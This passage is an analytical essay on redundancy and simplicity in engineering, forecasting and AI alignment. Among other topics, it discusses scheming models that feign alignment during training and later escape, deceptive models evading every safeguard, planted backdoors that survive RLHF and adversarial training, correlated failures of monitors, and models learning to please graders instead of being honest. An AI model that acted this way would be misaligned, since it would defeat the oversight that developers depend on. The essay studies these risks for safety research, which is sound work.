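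Redundancy brings further problems when the backups are people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

- A common-mode error can spread from one guard to the whole force. For instance, suppose that each guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of secretly working for thieves, and that one accomplice can let them in. Ten guards carry a 1% risk of this and a hundred guards carry a risk of nearly 10%.
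- Each guard may do less because somebody else will take up the slack, which Sagan calls social shirking.
- Managers who feel safer may take more risks elsewhere, which he calls overcompensation.

The space shuttle Challenger may be an example of overcompensation. NASA had long known that the rubber O-rings sealing the shuttle's rocket boosters were a problem, but each had a second ring behind it, and no failure had ever got through both. Downer suggests that confidence in the second ring contributed to the decision to launch in 1986. *Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) describes a similar effect in biology. When an organism corrects the errors of its components, there is less evolutionary pressure on the components, which may become less reliable over time.

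Sagan's paper shows how more guards could reduce security, but not that they usually do. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the main point, that it is wrong to treat guards like spare parts that don't influence one another. He thought the same issue arose almost anywhere managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

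### The case for complexity

Airliners are evidence against a general preference for simple designs. A modern airliner has over a million parts and relies on backups almost everywhere, even in its frame. Downer says that aircraft are generally as safe as regulators predict. An airliner with one engine, one hydraulic system and one pilot would be simpler but much more dangerous.

But Downer doubts that the reliability calculations deserve much credit for the record. Regulators have long experience with earlier aircraft and insist that new designs closely resemble them. They also work hard to keep backups from failing for the same reason. Aircraft can measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft far over oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine, so that one mechanic doesn't repeat a mistake on both. On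 a Lockheed L-1011, the same staff checked all three engines and left the same oil seals out of each.

Researchers have made a related case about people by studying "high-reliability organisations", groups that do dangerous and complicated work with few accidents, such as aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic controllers. They concluded that overlapping duties were one of the main reasons for the low number of accidents. On US Navy ships, members of a navigation team know parts of one another's jobs and have light enough workloads to notice one another's mistakes. Efficiency experts might cut this slack. However, the researchers chose these organisations for their good records. To show that overlap caused those records, somebody would also have to look for it in organisations that had accidents.

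Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that robustness is the main reason why complex systems are complex. A device that only had to work in ideal conditions would need a small fraction of the parts. The rest handle variation in temperature, components and load. Much of this extra machinery is feedback control, in which sensors measure what a system is doing and other parts correct it. Alderson and Doyle call plain duplication "a limited and blunt tool" by comparison. They also think automated controls are the main source of new fragility, because a system that depends on its controls can fail badly when those controls break or someone hijacks them.

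The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle had earlier built a mathematical model of this trade-off, described in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. In their best-known example, lightning strikes a tree in a forest and the fire spreads to every tree connected to it. A forester who knows where lightning usually strikes can leave gaps as firebreaks, and the best arrangement divides the forest into separate patches. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) notes that this forest produces a lot of timber but is extremely fragile if the pattern of lightning changes. A forest in which trees sprout at random does not have this fragility. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), Carlson and Doyle argue that the strength and the fragility are inevitably linked.

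The fragility comes from fitting a design to the conditions it is expected to face. Consider a 100-hectare strip of forest divided into twelve patches, where lightning strikes once and burns the patch it hits. If the strike has a 90% chance of landing in the western half, the best plan is to have nine small patches in the west and three large ones in the east. This plan loses 6.7 hectares on average, compared with 8.3 for twelve equal patches. If the weather changes and the strike has a 90% chance of landing in the east, the plan's average loss rises to 15.6 hectares, while equal patches still lose 8.3.

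Both forests have eleven firebreaks, so counting parts would not reveal that the planned one is fragile. It is fragile because the forester fitted it closely to one pattern of lightning. The simplest forest would have no firebreaks and would lose all 100 hectares wherever lightning struck. Highly optimised tolerance is therefore a better argument against close tuning than against complexity. A method with few parts can also be closely tuned, as SimPO's two awkward settings suggest.

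### Do alignment methods fail together?

AI developers have borrowed the idea of defence in depth from engineering. It means using several layers of protection, each meant to be enough alone, so that an accident requires all of them to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeal to it. If ten layers each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%. By the common-cause formula, the chance is already 1% if only a tenth of failures affect all ten layers.

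Dung and Mai examined which of seven alignment techniques could fail under each of seven conditions. Five of these techniques can, at least in principle, fit into current ways of training language models. One is RLHF. Another, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces some or all of the human judgements with those of a model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor. In debate, two models argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.

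The table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts on these five. "Early deception" means a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. "Emergent misalignment" means training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

| Could the technique fail because of... | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
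| its cost to developers | no | no | no | unclear | no |
| extreme or sudden gains in capability | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| early deception | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| collusion between AI systems | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| emergent misalignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| answers being as hard to judge as to produce | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| alignment training generalising badly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

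The first three techniques are the easiest to add to an existing model, and they have nearly the same weaknesses. By these verdicts, adding RLAIF to RLHF would cover none of the conditions that RLHF misses and would introduce the risk of collusion. Dung and Mai attribute most of the overlap to the techniques' shared training process, which runs from pretraining through fine-tuning to feedback. All three also assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

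Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Dung and Mai say that the two methods together prevent almost all of the failures on the list, if they turn out to be compatible. Both could still fail if alignment training generalises badly, which for representation engineering could mean teaching a model to deceive more effectively. Debate is also still largely theoretical, since Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses it.

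The remaining two techniques have fewer shared weaknesses but would cost far more. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results. A developer probably could not add either one cheaply to an existing model.

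These verdicts are judgements, and Dung and Mai describe them as exploratory and uncertain. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques with the same verdict might have very different failure rates. Two techniques that can fail under the same condition also won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. Knight and Leveson could measure how often programs failed together because they had a million test cases with known answers, but nobody has anything comparable for catastrophic misalignment.

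There is some experimental evidence for shared failures, however. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave language models a backdoor, a trigger in the prompt that set off bad behaviour. RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training could together fail to remove it. Because the researchers planted the backdoor, their result doesn't measure how often one would arise by accident, but it does show that three standard methods can miss the same problem. Anthropic admits in its 2026 Risk Report that many of its safety claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities, which would be a common cause of the same kind.

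### What carries over to trained models

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism applies directly to the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that calculates rewards, filters data and hides the model's reasoning from its graders. Programmers write this code, and other people can read it. OpenAI's reversed reward and Anthropic's exposed reasoning were both mistakes in such code, and shorter, plainer programs would have been easier to inspect.

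The same advice applies much less to the model itself. The seL4 team could prove its kernel correct because it had a precise specification to check the code against. Nobody has specified honesty or good judgement precisely enough for a proof, and the model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that no programmer wrote.

A system can also have one of Perrow's two properties without the other. Training is interactively complex, as the spread of references to goblins through ChatGPT's answers showed, but it need not be tightly coupled. Developers can pause a training run, and OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. They have less time to intervene when a model acts by itself on other people's computers, where it may do a lot of harm before anyone checks.

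The reasoning about common causes applies to alignment almost unchanged, and the problem is probably worse than in aircraft. Aircraft designers can put a wall between two engines, but alignment methods usually adjust the same network, and a monitor built from a copy of that network may overlook the same things. Using a model from another company might help, but Knight and Leveson's students also worked in separate places and still made the same mistakes. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again because language models have made them easy to write. If one model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect their mistakes to be independent.

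Unlike volcanic ash, which does not try to disable an aircraft's engines, a deceptive model might look for a way past every safeguard. Its ability to do so would be a common cause of failure across the safeguards, and would grow with the model's capability. Aviation's habit of staying close to proven designs is also hard for AI developers to copy. They build new models partly to do things that earlier ones could not, so a good record with the old models is weaker evidence about the new ones.

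One advantage developers have over aircraft engineers is that they can run the same model as often as they like. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of harmful responses. A developer could show both the same 100,000 harmful responses and count how many got past both. Independent monitors would jointly miss about 10, and monitors that shared a tenth of their failures would miss about 108. The test takes little compute and would show whether the second monitor was worth having, at least for the kinds of harmful responses the developer thought to include.

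## Does simplicity help a trained model learn what was meant?

Training has the same limit as a test of two monitors, because the examples cover only the cases that developers thought to include. Many different rules fit any set of examples, and what a model does in other cases depends on which one it has learned. Learning theory gives a reason to hope the model learns a simple one. A short rule that fits thousands of examples is unlikely to fit them by luck, so it will probably fit new examples too. Mathematicians have proved a version of this claim, but it guarantees much less than alignment requires.

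### The Occam bound

The result is known as an Occam bound, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses it to explain why neural networks work on new data. Take a rule with a description *K* bits long, and measure its error on *n* examples. With probability at least 1 − *d*,

true error ≤ observed error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / 2*n*),

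where the true error is the share of new cases that the rule would get wrong. With 10,000 examples and *d* = 0.05, the margin is about 6 percentage points for a rule of 100 bits. For a rule of 10,000 bits it is 59 points, which is useless for a yes-or-no question because random guessing is wrong only half the time. It would take about 960,000 examples to bring that margin down to 6 points.

The proof starts with a single rule chosen before looking at the examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its observed error by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*nt*²). But training searches a vast number of rules and keeps one that scores well, so it may keep a bad rule that scored well by luck. The proof therefore divides the total risk *d* among all the rules, giving a rule of *K* bits a share of *d* × 2^−*K*. These shares add up to at most *d*, provided no rule's description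 is the beginning of another's. Setting e^(−2*nt*²) equal to a rule's share and solving for *t* gives the margin in the formula.

Simplicity matters in this proof only because the same examples both select the rule and score it. If developers score the finished model on 10,000 held-out examples instead, the term with *K* disappears and the margin is 1.2 points, however complicated the model is. A developer who can afford a good held-out test gets a better guarantee from the test than from simplicity. (The advantage shrinks if they keep using the same test to choose between models.)

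The bound also requires that the way of describing rules be chosen before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, one could give a one-bit name to whichever rule fit the data. For a neural network, Wilson suggests measuring *K* by the size of the file needed to store the trained model. Researchers have used bounds of this kind to show, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6% of new images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures.

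The description can refer to anything that existed before the data. For an alignment method, this could include the pretrained network, as long as the alignment examples were independent of it. *K* would then measure only the change the method made to the network, which might be small even in a trillion-parameter model.

For alignment, the bound's most important assumption is that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. The bound therefore gives no guarantee when users bring new kinds of task, when an adversary searches for weak points, or when a model gains abilities that nobody could test before. It also limits only the average error. A model that is wrong 1% of the time might make all of its errors on the rare requests where mistakes do the most harm.

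In an Occam bound, "error" means disagreement with the labels. Such a bound could have shown that labelers would keep liking the sentences that OpenAI's early summariser copied, but not that the model had learned to summarise.

### Why very large networks still generalise

Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, so they could memorise every example and learn nothing else. Wilson argues that they generalise because training tends to produce simple functions, and that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complex a learned function is.

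He illustrates this with polynomials, which are curves built from powers of *x*. One model in his experiment could use powers up to the fifteenth, but higher powers carried a larger penalty, so it used them only when the data required them. He compared it with an unpenalised version and with a model limited to *x*², on three problems with between 10 and 100 training points. The penalised model did at least as well as the others in every case.

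The same preference helps explain double descent. As researchers enlarge a network while keeping its training data fixed, its error on new data often falls, then rises, then falls again. The older view of learning as a trade-off between bias and variance predicts the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall.

The rise in test error ends at about the size where the network can first fit every training example. At that size there are few ways to fit them all, and the one that training finds may be contorted. A larger network can fit them in many ways, so training can end up at a smoother one. The simplest case has one example and two parameters, which must satisfy *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2. The values 100 and −98 fit, but the standard least-squares solution is 1 and 1, which has the smallest sum of squares. Double descent became famous in 2019 as a puzzle about neural networks, but Wilson traces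 it to 1989 and reproduces it in a linear model.

Larger networks may even learn simpler functions than smaller ones. Wilson reports that trained models with more parameters can take up less memory when compressed. Nobody has fully explained this. One suggestion is that simple solutions tend to be "flat", meaning that small changes to the parameters barely affect the fit, and that flat solutions fill a growing share of the possibilities as a network gets bigger.

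A network can fit its training data and still do badly on new data. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks classified almost all of their training examples correctly but got less than 53% right on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the same test, even though the bad networks lay close to its path through the space of possible parameters.

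The number of parameters a method trains is therefore weak evidence about whether the model will learn a simple rule. A model may learn a simpler rule from a method that adjusts a billion parameters than from one that adjusts a million.

### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

A preference for simple rules helps only if the intended rule is among the simplest that fit the training data. In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, so that a zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the image, but the networks relied on the digit, which is easier to recognise, and ignored the photograph. When the researchers shuffled the digits, the networks did no better than chance.

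Something similar happened to a game-playing system that Langosco and colleagues described in 2023. They trained it to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right. "Go right" and "get the coin" are both short rules, and both would have scored perfectly in training. The Occam bound holds equally for both as long as the coin stays where it was, so a developer can't use it to determine which rule the system has learned.

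According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. The system could have learned some strange rule that fitted only these new episodes, but it learned to go for the coin. Once the data had ruled out the shortcut, the preference for simplicity helped the system learn what the developers meant. But the developers had to know which shortcut to rule out, and although that is easy when the goal is to reach a coin, it is much harder when the goal is honesty.

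Alignment researchers worry more about another shortcut, "please the grader". People want a model to be honest, but training rewards whatever the graders approve of. "Be honest" and "please the grader" lead to the same answers when the graders judge correctly, but "please the grader" fits the data better when the graders make consistent mistakes.

Suppose graders prefer flattery to honesty in 300 of 10,000 comparisons, always in the same sort of situation. Describing all the labels with the rule "be honest" would then require a list of the 300 exceptions, which takes about 1,900 bits. If training balances fit against simplicity as an ideal compression program would, the model learns honesty only if honesty takes at least 1,900 fewer bits to describe than the graders' preferences. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same graders would raise that figure to about 19,000. Real training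 does not follow this calculation exactly. But the calculation shows why more data with the same flaw can favor the wrong rule, so correcting the labels would help more than simplifying the method.

### Why narrow bad training spreads

Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task also behaves badly elsewhere, may be another result of a preference for simple rules. Suppose developers fine-tune a model only on reckless financial advice. The rule "give harmful advice" fits these examples perfectly. So does "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else", but that rule adds an exception that no example rewards the model for learning.

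Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by training models to write insecure code. In 2025, Turner and colleagues built cleaner versions of the experiment with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. Soligo and colleagues (2026) then compared models that had learned to misbehave generally with models that had learned to misbehave only in the training domain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach, on measures of efficiency and stability.

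Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution another way. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell during each run. A run that found a narrow solution should have learned the financial advice at least as well as other runs while behaving better on unrelated questions. They found no convincing case. The largest gap of this kind between two runs kept shrinking as they collected more answers from each model, as it would if it were mostly noise. In most of their other experiments, too, the better a model learned its narrow data, the worse it behaved in general.

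This is weak evidence that the broad rule is the easy one to learn. The schedule test used one model and one dataset, and changing the step size may be a poor way to reach a different solution. Another of their results suggests that simplicity isn't the whole explanation. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. The downvoted answers did more damage, but even the upvoted ones caused some broad misalignment. The upvoted answers contain no harmful rule to generalise, so some of the damage may occur because fine-tuning overwrites a model's earlier safety training.

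Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to the idea that a model picks up one general tendency to be bad. They tested twelve combinations of model and dataset on 822 prompts from real users, chosen because each could be answered maliciously. Before training each model on bad examples, they measured how far each prompt lay from those examples in the model's internal activations. After training, another model scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

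The trained models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07. When Li and colleagues told a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference, so the trained models had not simply adopted an evil persona.

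They also found that rewriting the same content in another format, for example turning bad medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models trained on different bad datasets develop nearly the same "misalignment direction", a pattern in their activations that researchers can add or remove to make behaviour worse or better. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions in one model had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it behave worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that the original evidence for a shared direction came only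 from fine-tuned versions of a single model.

The correlation of −0.73 warrants caution for three reasons. It comes from the layer of each network where the relationship was strongest, although many other layers showed it too. The judging model's scores correlated only moderately with human scores, at about 0.6. In three of the four datasets, the prompts closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, which may make them easier to answer badly.

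Even so, the results suggest that these models learned something closer to "give harmful advice in situations like these" than to "give harmful advice", with the model's own representations determining which situations are alike. If so, a developer who can describe the intended behaviour in one English sentence can't assume that the model has an equally simple way of representing it.

### Is scheming a simple solution?

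The most serious version of this worry is that scheming might be the simplest way to do well in training. A scheming model has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well during training because this helps it gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, sets out the argument for this worry and examines how strong it is.

The argument assumes that training favours models with simple goals. A model that behaves well because it wants what its developers want needs a fairly specific goal, such as being helpful, harmless and honest. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them. Training can therefore give a schemer the simplest goal available, which it can't do for an honest model.

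Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but he thinks the difference may be tiny. A schemer has to understand honesty to fake it, so it can't save parameters by leaving the concept out. Leaving it out would save only about a millionth of a model with a trillion parameters, if the model has at least 10,000 concepts that complex and they take up at most 1% of it. The only saving is in how the model marks one of its concepts as its goal. A model with 2^50 concepts (about a million billion) could give each a 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the model.

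Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simple algorithms do better because they leave more parameters free for other work, in which case 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matter. But if training picks a model with probability proportional to 2^−*K*, the weighting used in the Occam bound, a saving of 50 bits would make the schemer about a million billion times as likely. Any added complexity would count just as heavily against the schemer. Carlsmith notes elsewhere that schemers must do reasoning that other models don't need, such as deciding to play along with training. If the machinery for this took 60 bits, the honest model would be about a thousand times as likely as the schemer. Nobody can measure either quantity to within 10 bits, so under this weighting we can't use the argument to work out which model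 is more likely.

Carlsmith also objects that if training searched for the simplest possible goal, it should produce models with goals unrelated to anything in their training. For example, a model that learns to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. He doubts that this would happen. Goals prominent in training may be easier for a model to adopt, but that would also make the goal its developers intended easier to adopt.

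Belrose and Pope reject the whole line of reasoning. They mainly argue against a related claim, known as a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes this as inferring that one kind of result is likely because there are many more possible results of that kind. The argument they oppose is that many goals lead to scheming and few lead to honest good behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer.

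Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, yet networks do learn to add, and wider ones usually learn to do it better. Training is not a random draw from the functions that fit the data, so we cannot infer from the number of bad functions how likely training is to produce one.

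This defeats an argument that counts every function as equally likely. It is less effective against the simplicity argument, for which Belrose and Pope offer a second parody. They say that a network that overfits could do something very simple outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should also favour overfitting. But such a network would have to distinguish its training problems from all the others. Specifying those 992 problems out of 100 million would take roughly 18,000 bits if they were chosen at random, and a general program for addition is far shorter. If training favours simplicity, we should therefore expect networks to learn to add, as they do.

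In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes similarly calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". A short description leaves many details open, so many specific models match it, and a count that allows for this does not predict overfitting. Byrnes thinks it still predicts misaligned goals. A rule such as "pursue whatever goal happened to be there at the start" is short, and a capable schemer with any such goal would do well in training. Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity has set the weights. It probably adds very little, so the dispute still depends on which goals are simple for a network, as it did for Carlsmith.

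Belrose and Pope also give direct reasons to think that networks are biased against scheming. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. Networks can learn sharp changes, as the backdoored models of Hubinger and colleagues did, but those researchers rewarded the change. Whether it would arise without a reward is an open question.

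Their deeper objection is that a model may have a large collection of habits that different situations trigger, rather than a goal stored in one place. Its "goal" may just be a convenient summary of those habits. If so, it makes no sense to ask how many bits training could save by swapping one goal for another. Carlsmith assumes in his calculation that the goal is stored separately, though he doubts that real models are so tidy. The assumption is more plausible for systems that make long-term plans, which are the systems that people worried about scheming have in mind. Byrnes, in his version of the argument, assumes a model that is already good at planning and deception.

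Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their case does not justify nearly that much confidence. Refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming, and their positive evidence about what networks tend to learn takes up only a few short paragraphs. Carlsmith's conclusion that schemers may have a simplicity advantage, but probably a small one, is easier to defend.

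The Occam bound cannot show that a model learned what was meant, because it would also hold for a schemer, such as a model that misbehaved only when it detected a real opportunity to escape. That model would make no errors in training or on held-out examples from the same source, so the bound would correctly predict good behaviour on more examples of that kind. To find the problem, developers would have to stage a convincing opportunity to escape or find signs of the plan inside the model.

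## What do forecasting, finance and regulation show about simple rules?

The Occam bound gives no guarantee once new cases stop resembling the old ones. Forecasters, investors and bank regulators face that problem constantly, and they can check afterwards which rule did better. Simple rules have done better in many of these comparisons but worse in some large ones, mostly where the complex rules had plenty of relevant data.

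### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a bakery's weekly sales vary around a true average of 110 loaves, with a standard deviation of 30. The baker doesn't know the average. To predict next week's sales, she can guess 100 every time or take the average of the last *n* weeks. For either rule,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far the rule's predictions miss on average. Variance is how much a prediction would change if the baker had recorded different weeks. Noise is the variation in sales that no rule can predict, which is 30² = 900.

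The fixed guess has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 100 + 0 + 900 = 1,000. The average of past weeks has no bias, but its variance is 900/*n*, where *n* is the number of weeks of records. With four weeks, its expected squared error is 225 + 900 = 1,125, so the baker would do better to use the fixed guess. The two rules have the same error at nine weeks, and at 25 weeks the average has the lower error, 936.

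Now suppose she has 25 weeks of records when a rival opens and true average sales fall to 95. Her average now has a bias of 15, which raises its error to 1,161, while the fixed guess has an error of 925. If sales had risen to 125 instead, her average would still have an error of 1,161, but the fixed guess would have an error of 1,525. So a change in the world favours the crude rule only if that rule fits the new conditions better than the old data do.

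A rule with more adjustable numbers usually has more variance, although very large neural networks can be an exception. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a paper by two Bank of England officials, shows how large the effect can be. They generated artificial share-price data from a known formula, then used models of varying complexity to forecast the prices' volatility. With less than about two years of daily data, a simpler model beat the one with exactly the right form. The correct model needed some 400 years of data to overtake a much simpler one, because it had more numbers to estimate.

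### Adding things up with equal weights

To predict how applicants will perform, a university can combine their grades and test scores by regression, which finds the weights that best fit past students. It could also put the measures on a common scale and add them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, compared both methods with the judgement of experts or other people making the same prediction. The table shows how strongly each set of predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

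| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from 11 test scores (861 patients) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, from 10 measures (90 students) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, from 3 measures (111 students) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression clearly beat equal weights only in the study with 78 patients per test score. The study of first-year grades had nine students per measure. Dawes reports that regression needs roughly 15 to 20 cases per predictor before it beats equal weights, depending partly on how the predictors relate to one another. For the faculty ratings, the regression weights came from half the students, about 18 per measure, and equal weights still did better.

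Equal weights work because predictions often change little when the weights do. If two measures are uncorrelated, predictions that weight the first twice as heavily as the second correlate 0.80 with predictions that do the reverse. Getting the direction wrong, for example by counting high grades against an applicant, would do much more damage. Dawes therefore considers experts important for choosing the measures and deciding whether each counts for or against, but he thinks people are much worse at combining them.

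Equal weighting can also help when there is no outcome to fit the weights to. In the 1970s, Denver officials disagreed about which bullets the police should use. Researchers asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, then weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the standard one, and the city adopted it. Dawes adds that only eight bullets were worth considering, because for each of the rest, another bullet was at least as good on all three ratings. Any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight.

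### Forecasting contests

In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) searched for every study that compared simple and complex methods, and found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. The simple method was more accurate than the complex one, or about as accurate, in 84% of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% more error on average.

Green and Armstrong define "simple" unusually, calling a forecasting method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. One model they count as simple gave equal weight to all 27 variables from nine models of American presidential elections. Its error was 29% lower than that of the most accurate original model. Green and Armstrong also decided for themselves which methods were simple, and they describe their estimate of the effect as crude. Armstrong was hardly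 neutral, since he had been publishing evidence against complex methods since the 1970s.

The M competitions, started by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, are better evidence because all the entrants forecast the same data. In each one, entrants predict the next values of many series, such as monthly sales. Green and Armstrong calculated that a few simple methods had 34% less error than the complex ones in the first competition, published in 1982, 27% less in the second, and just under 1% less in the third, published in 2000. They suggest that the gap shrank because contestants had learned to enter simpler methods. Complex methods may also have been improving, and the next two competitions support that explanation.

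The fourth competition, in 2018, used 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, won with a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent observations more weight. His forecasts had about 9% less error than the organisers' benchmark, a plain average of three exponential-smoothing forecasts. All six entries that used machine learning alone did worse than the benchmark. The fifth competition, in 2020, asked for forecasts of daily sales at Walmart. The winner averaged forecasts from many sets of decision trees and had about 22% less error than the best simple benchmark.

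Bias and variance help explain why complex methods did so well. A single series is short, but Smyl trained his network on many series at once, which gave it far more data per parameter. His method still fitted some parameters separately to each series. The Walmart data contained more than 42,000 related series, including totals for stores and departments, which gave entrants even more to learn from. The winner's complex method also used Dawes's simple rule, combining its models' forecasts in an equally weighted average.

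Only 7.5% of the about 5,500 teams in the Walmart contest beat the best exponential-smoothing benchmark, and fewer than half beat a forecast that repeated the last observed value. Not every losing entry was complex, but the results suggest that choosing a complex method is risky without a good test to show which one works. The organisers had such a test because they could wait four weeks and compare the forecasts with actual sales.

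The sixth competition, which ended in 2023, was about financial markets, where patterns are weaker and tend to disappear when people trade on them. Entrants predicted how 100 shares and funds would rank and chose how to invest in them. Most teams failed to beat benchmarks that gave every asset the same chances in the ranking and the same amount of money.

### Dividing money equally

Investors have a well-known formula for doing better than splitting their money equally among assets. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the best balance of risk and return from each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how the returns move together. With 25 assets, an investor must estimate 350 numbers to use the formula.

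*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested Markowitz's method and extensions of it, 14 models in all, on seven datasets. None was consistently better than 1/N, the rule of putting an equal share of the money into each asset. One measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of that return. In an earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), Markowitz's portfolio of American industry sectors had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 on the data used to choose it, but only 0.08 on later data. Equal division scored 0.19.

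The draft gives an example of how a small error can have such a large effect. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If an investor mistakenly estimates the first return as 9%, the formula puts 635% of her money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. Because the formula treats the assets as nearly interchangeable, even a slight difference in estimated return leads to a very large trade.

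DeMiguel and colleagues used realistic figures for American shares to calculate that Markowitz's basic method would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Books on simple rules of thumb often repeat the second figure as "five hundred years", but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research is messier than that. The figure applies to one method and one number of assets. Other methods did better, especially those that banned negative holdings and ignored expected returns, which are hard to estimate. One of these had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in four of the six datasets for which the draft reports results, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* similarly recommends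 a middle course that uses limited information, such as each asset's volatility.

Complex methods have done better on more recent data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again, no method beat equal division on every dataset and measure. But the original methods had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than equal division in 19 of 72 comparisons, whereas the original study found five such cases. At the threshold used, about seven of the 72 would have come out that way by chance if the methods were really equal. Gelmini and Uberti think the main reason for the increase is that markets have been more volatile. The methods also did better with more data. Their tables show eight such wins with 60 months of data, 19 with 120 months, and 24 with all the data available at the time.

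### Measuring the safety of banks

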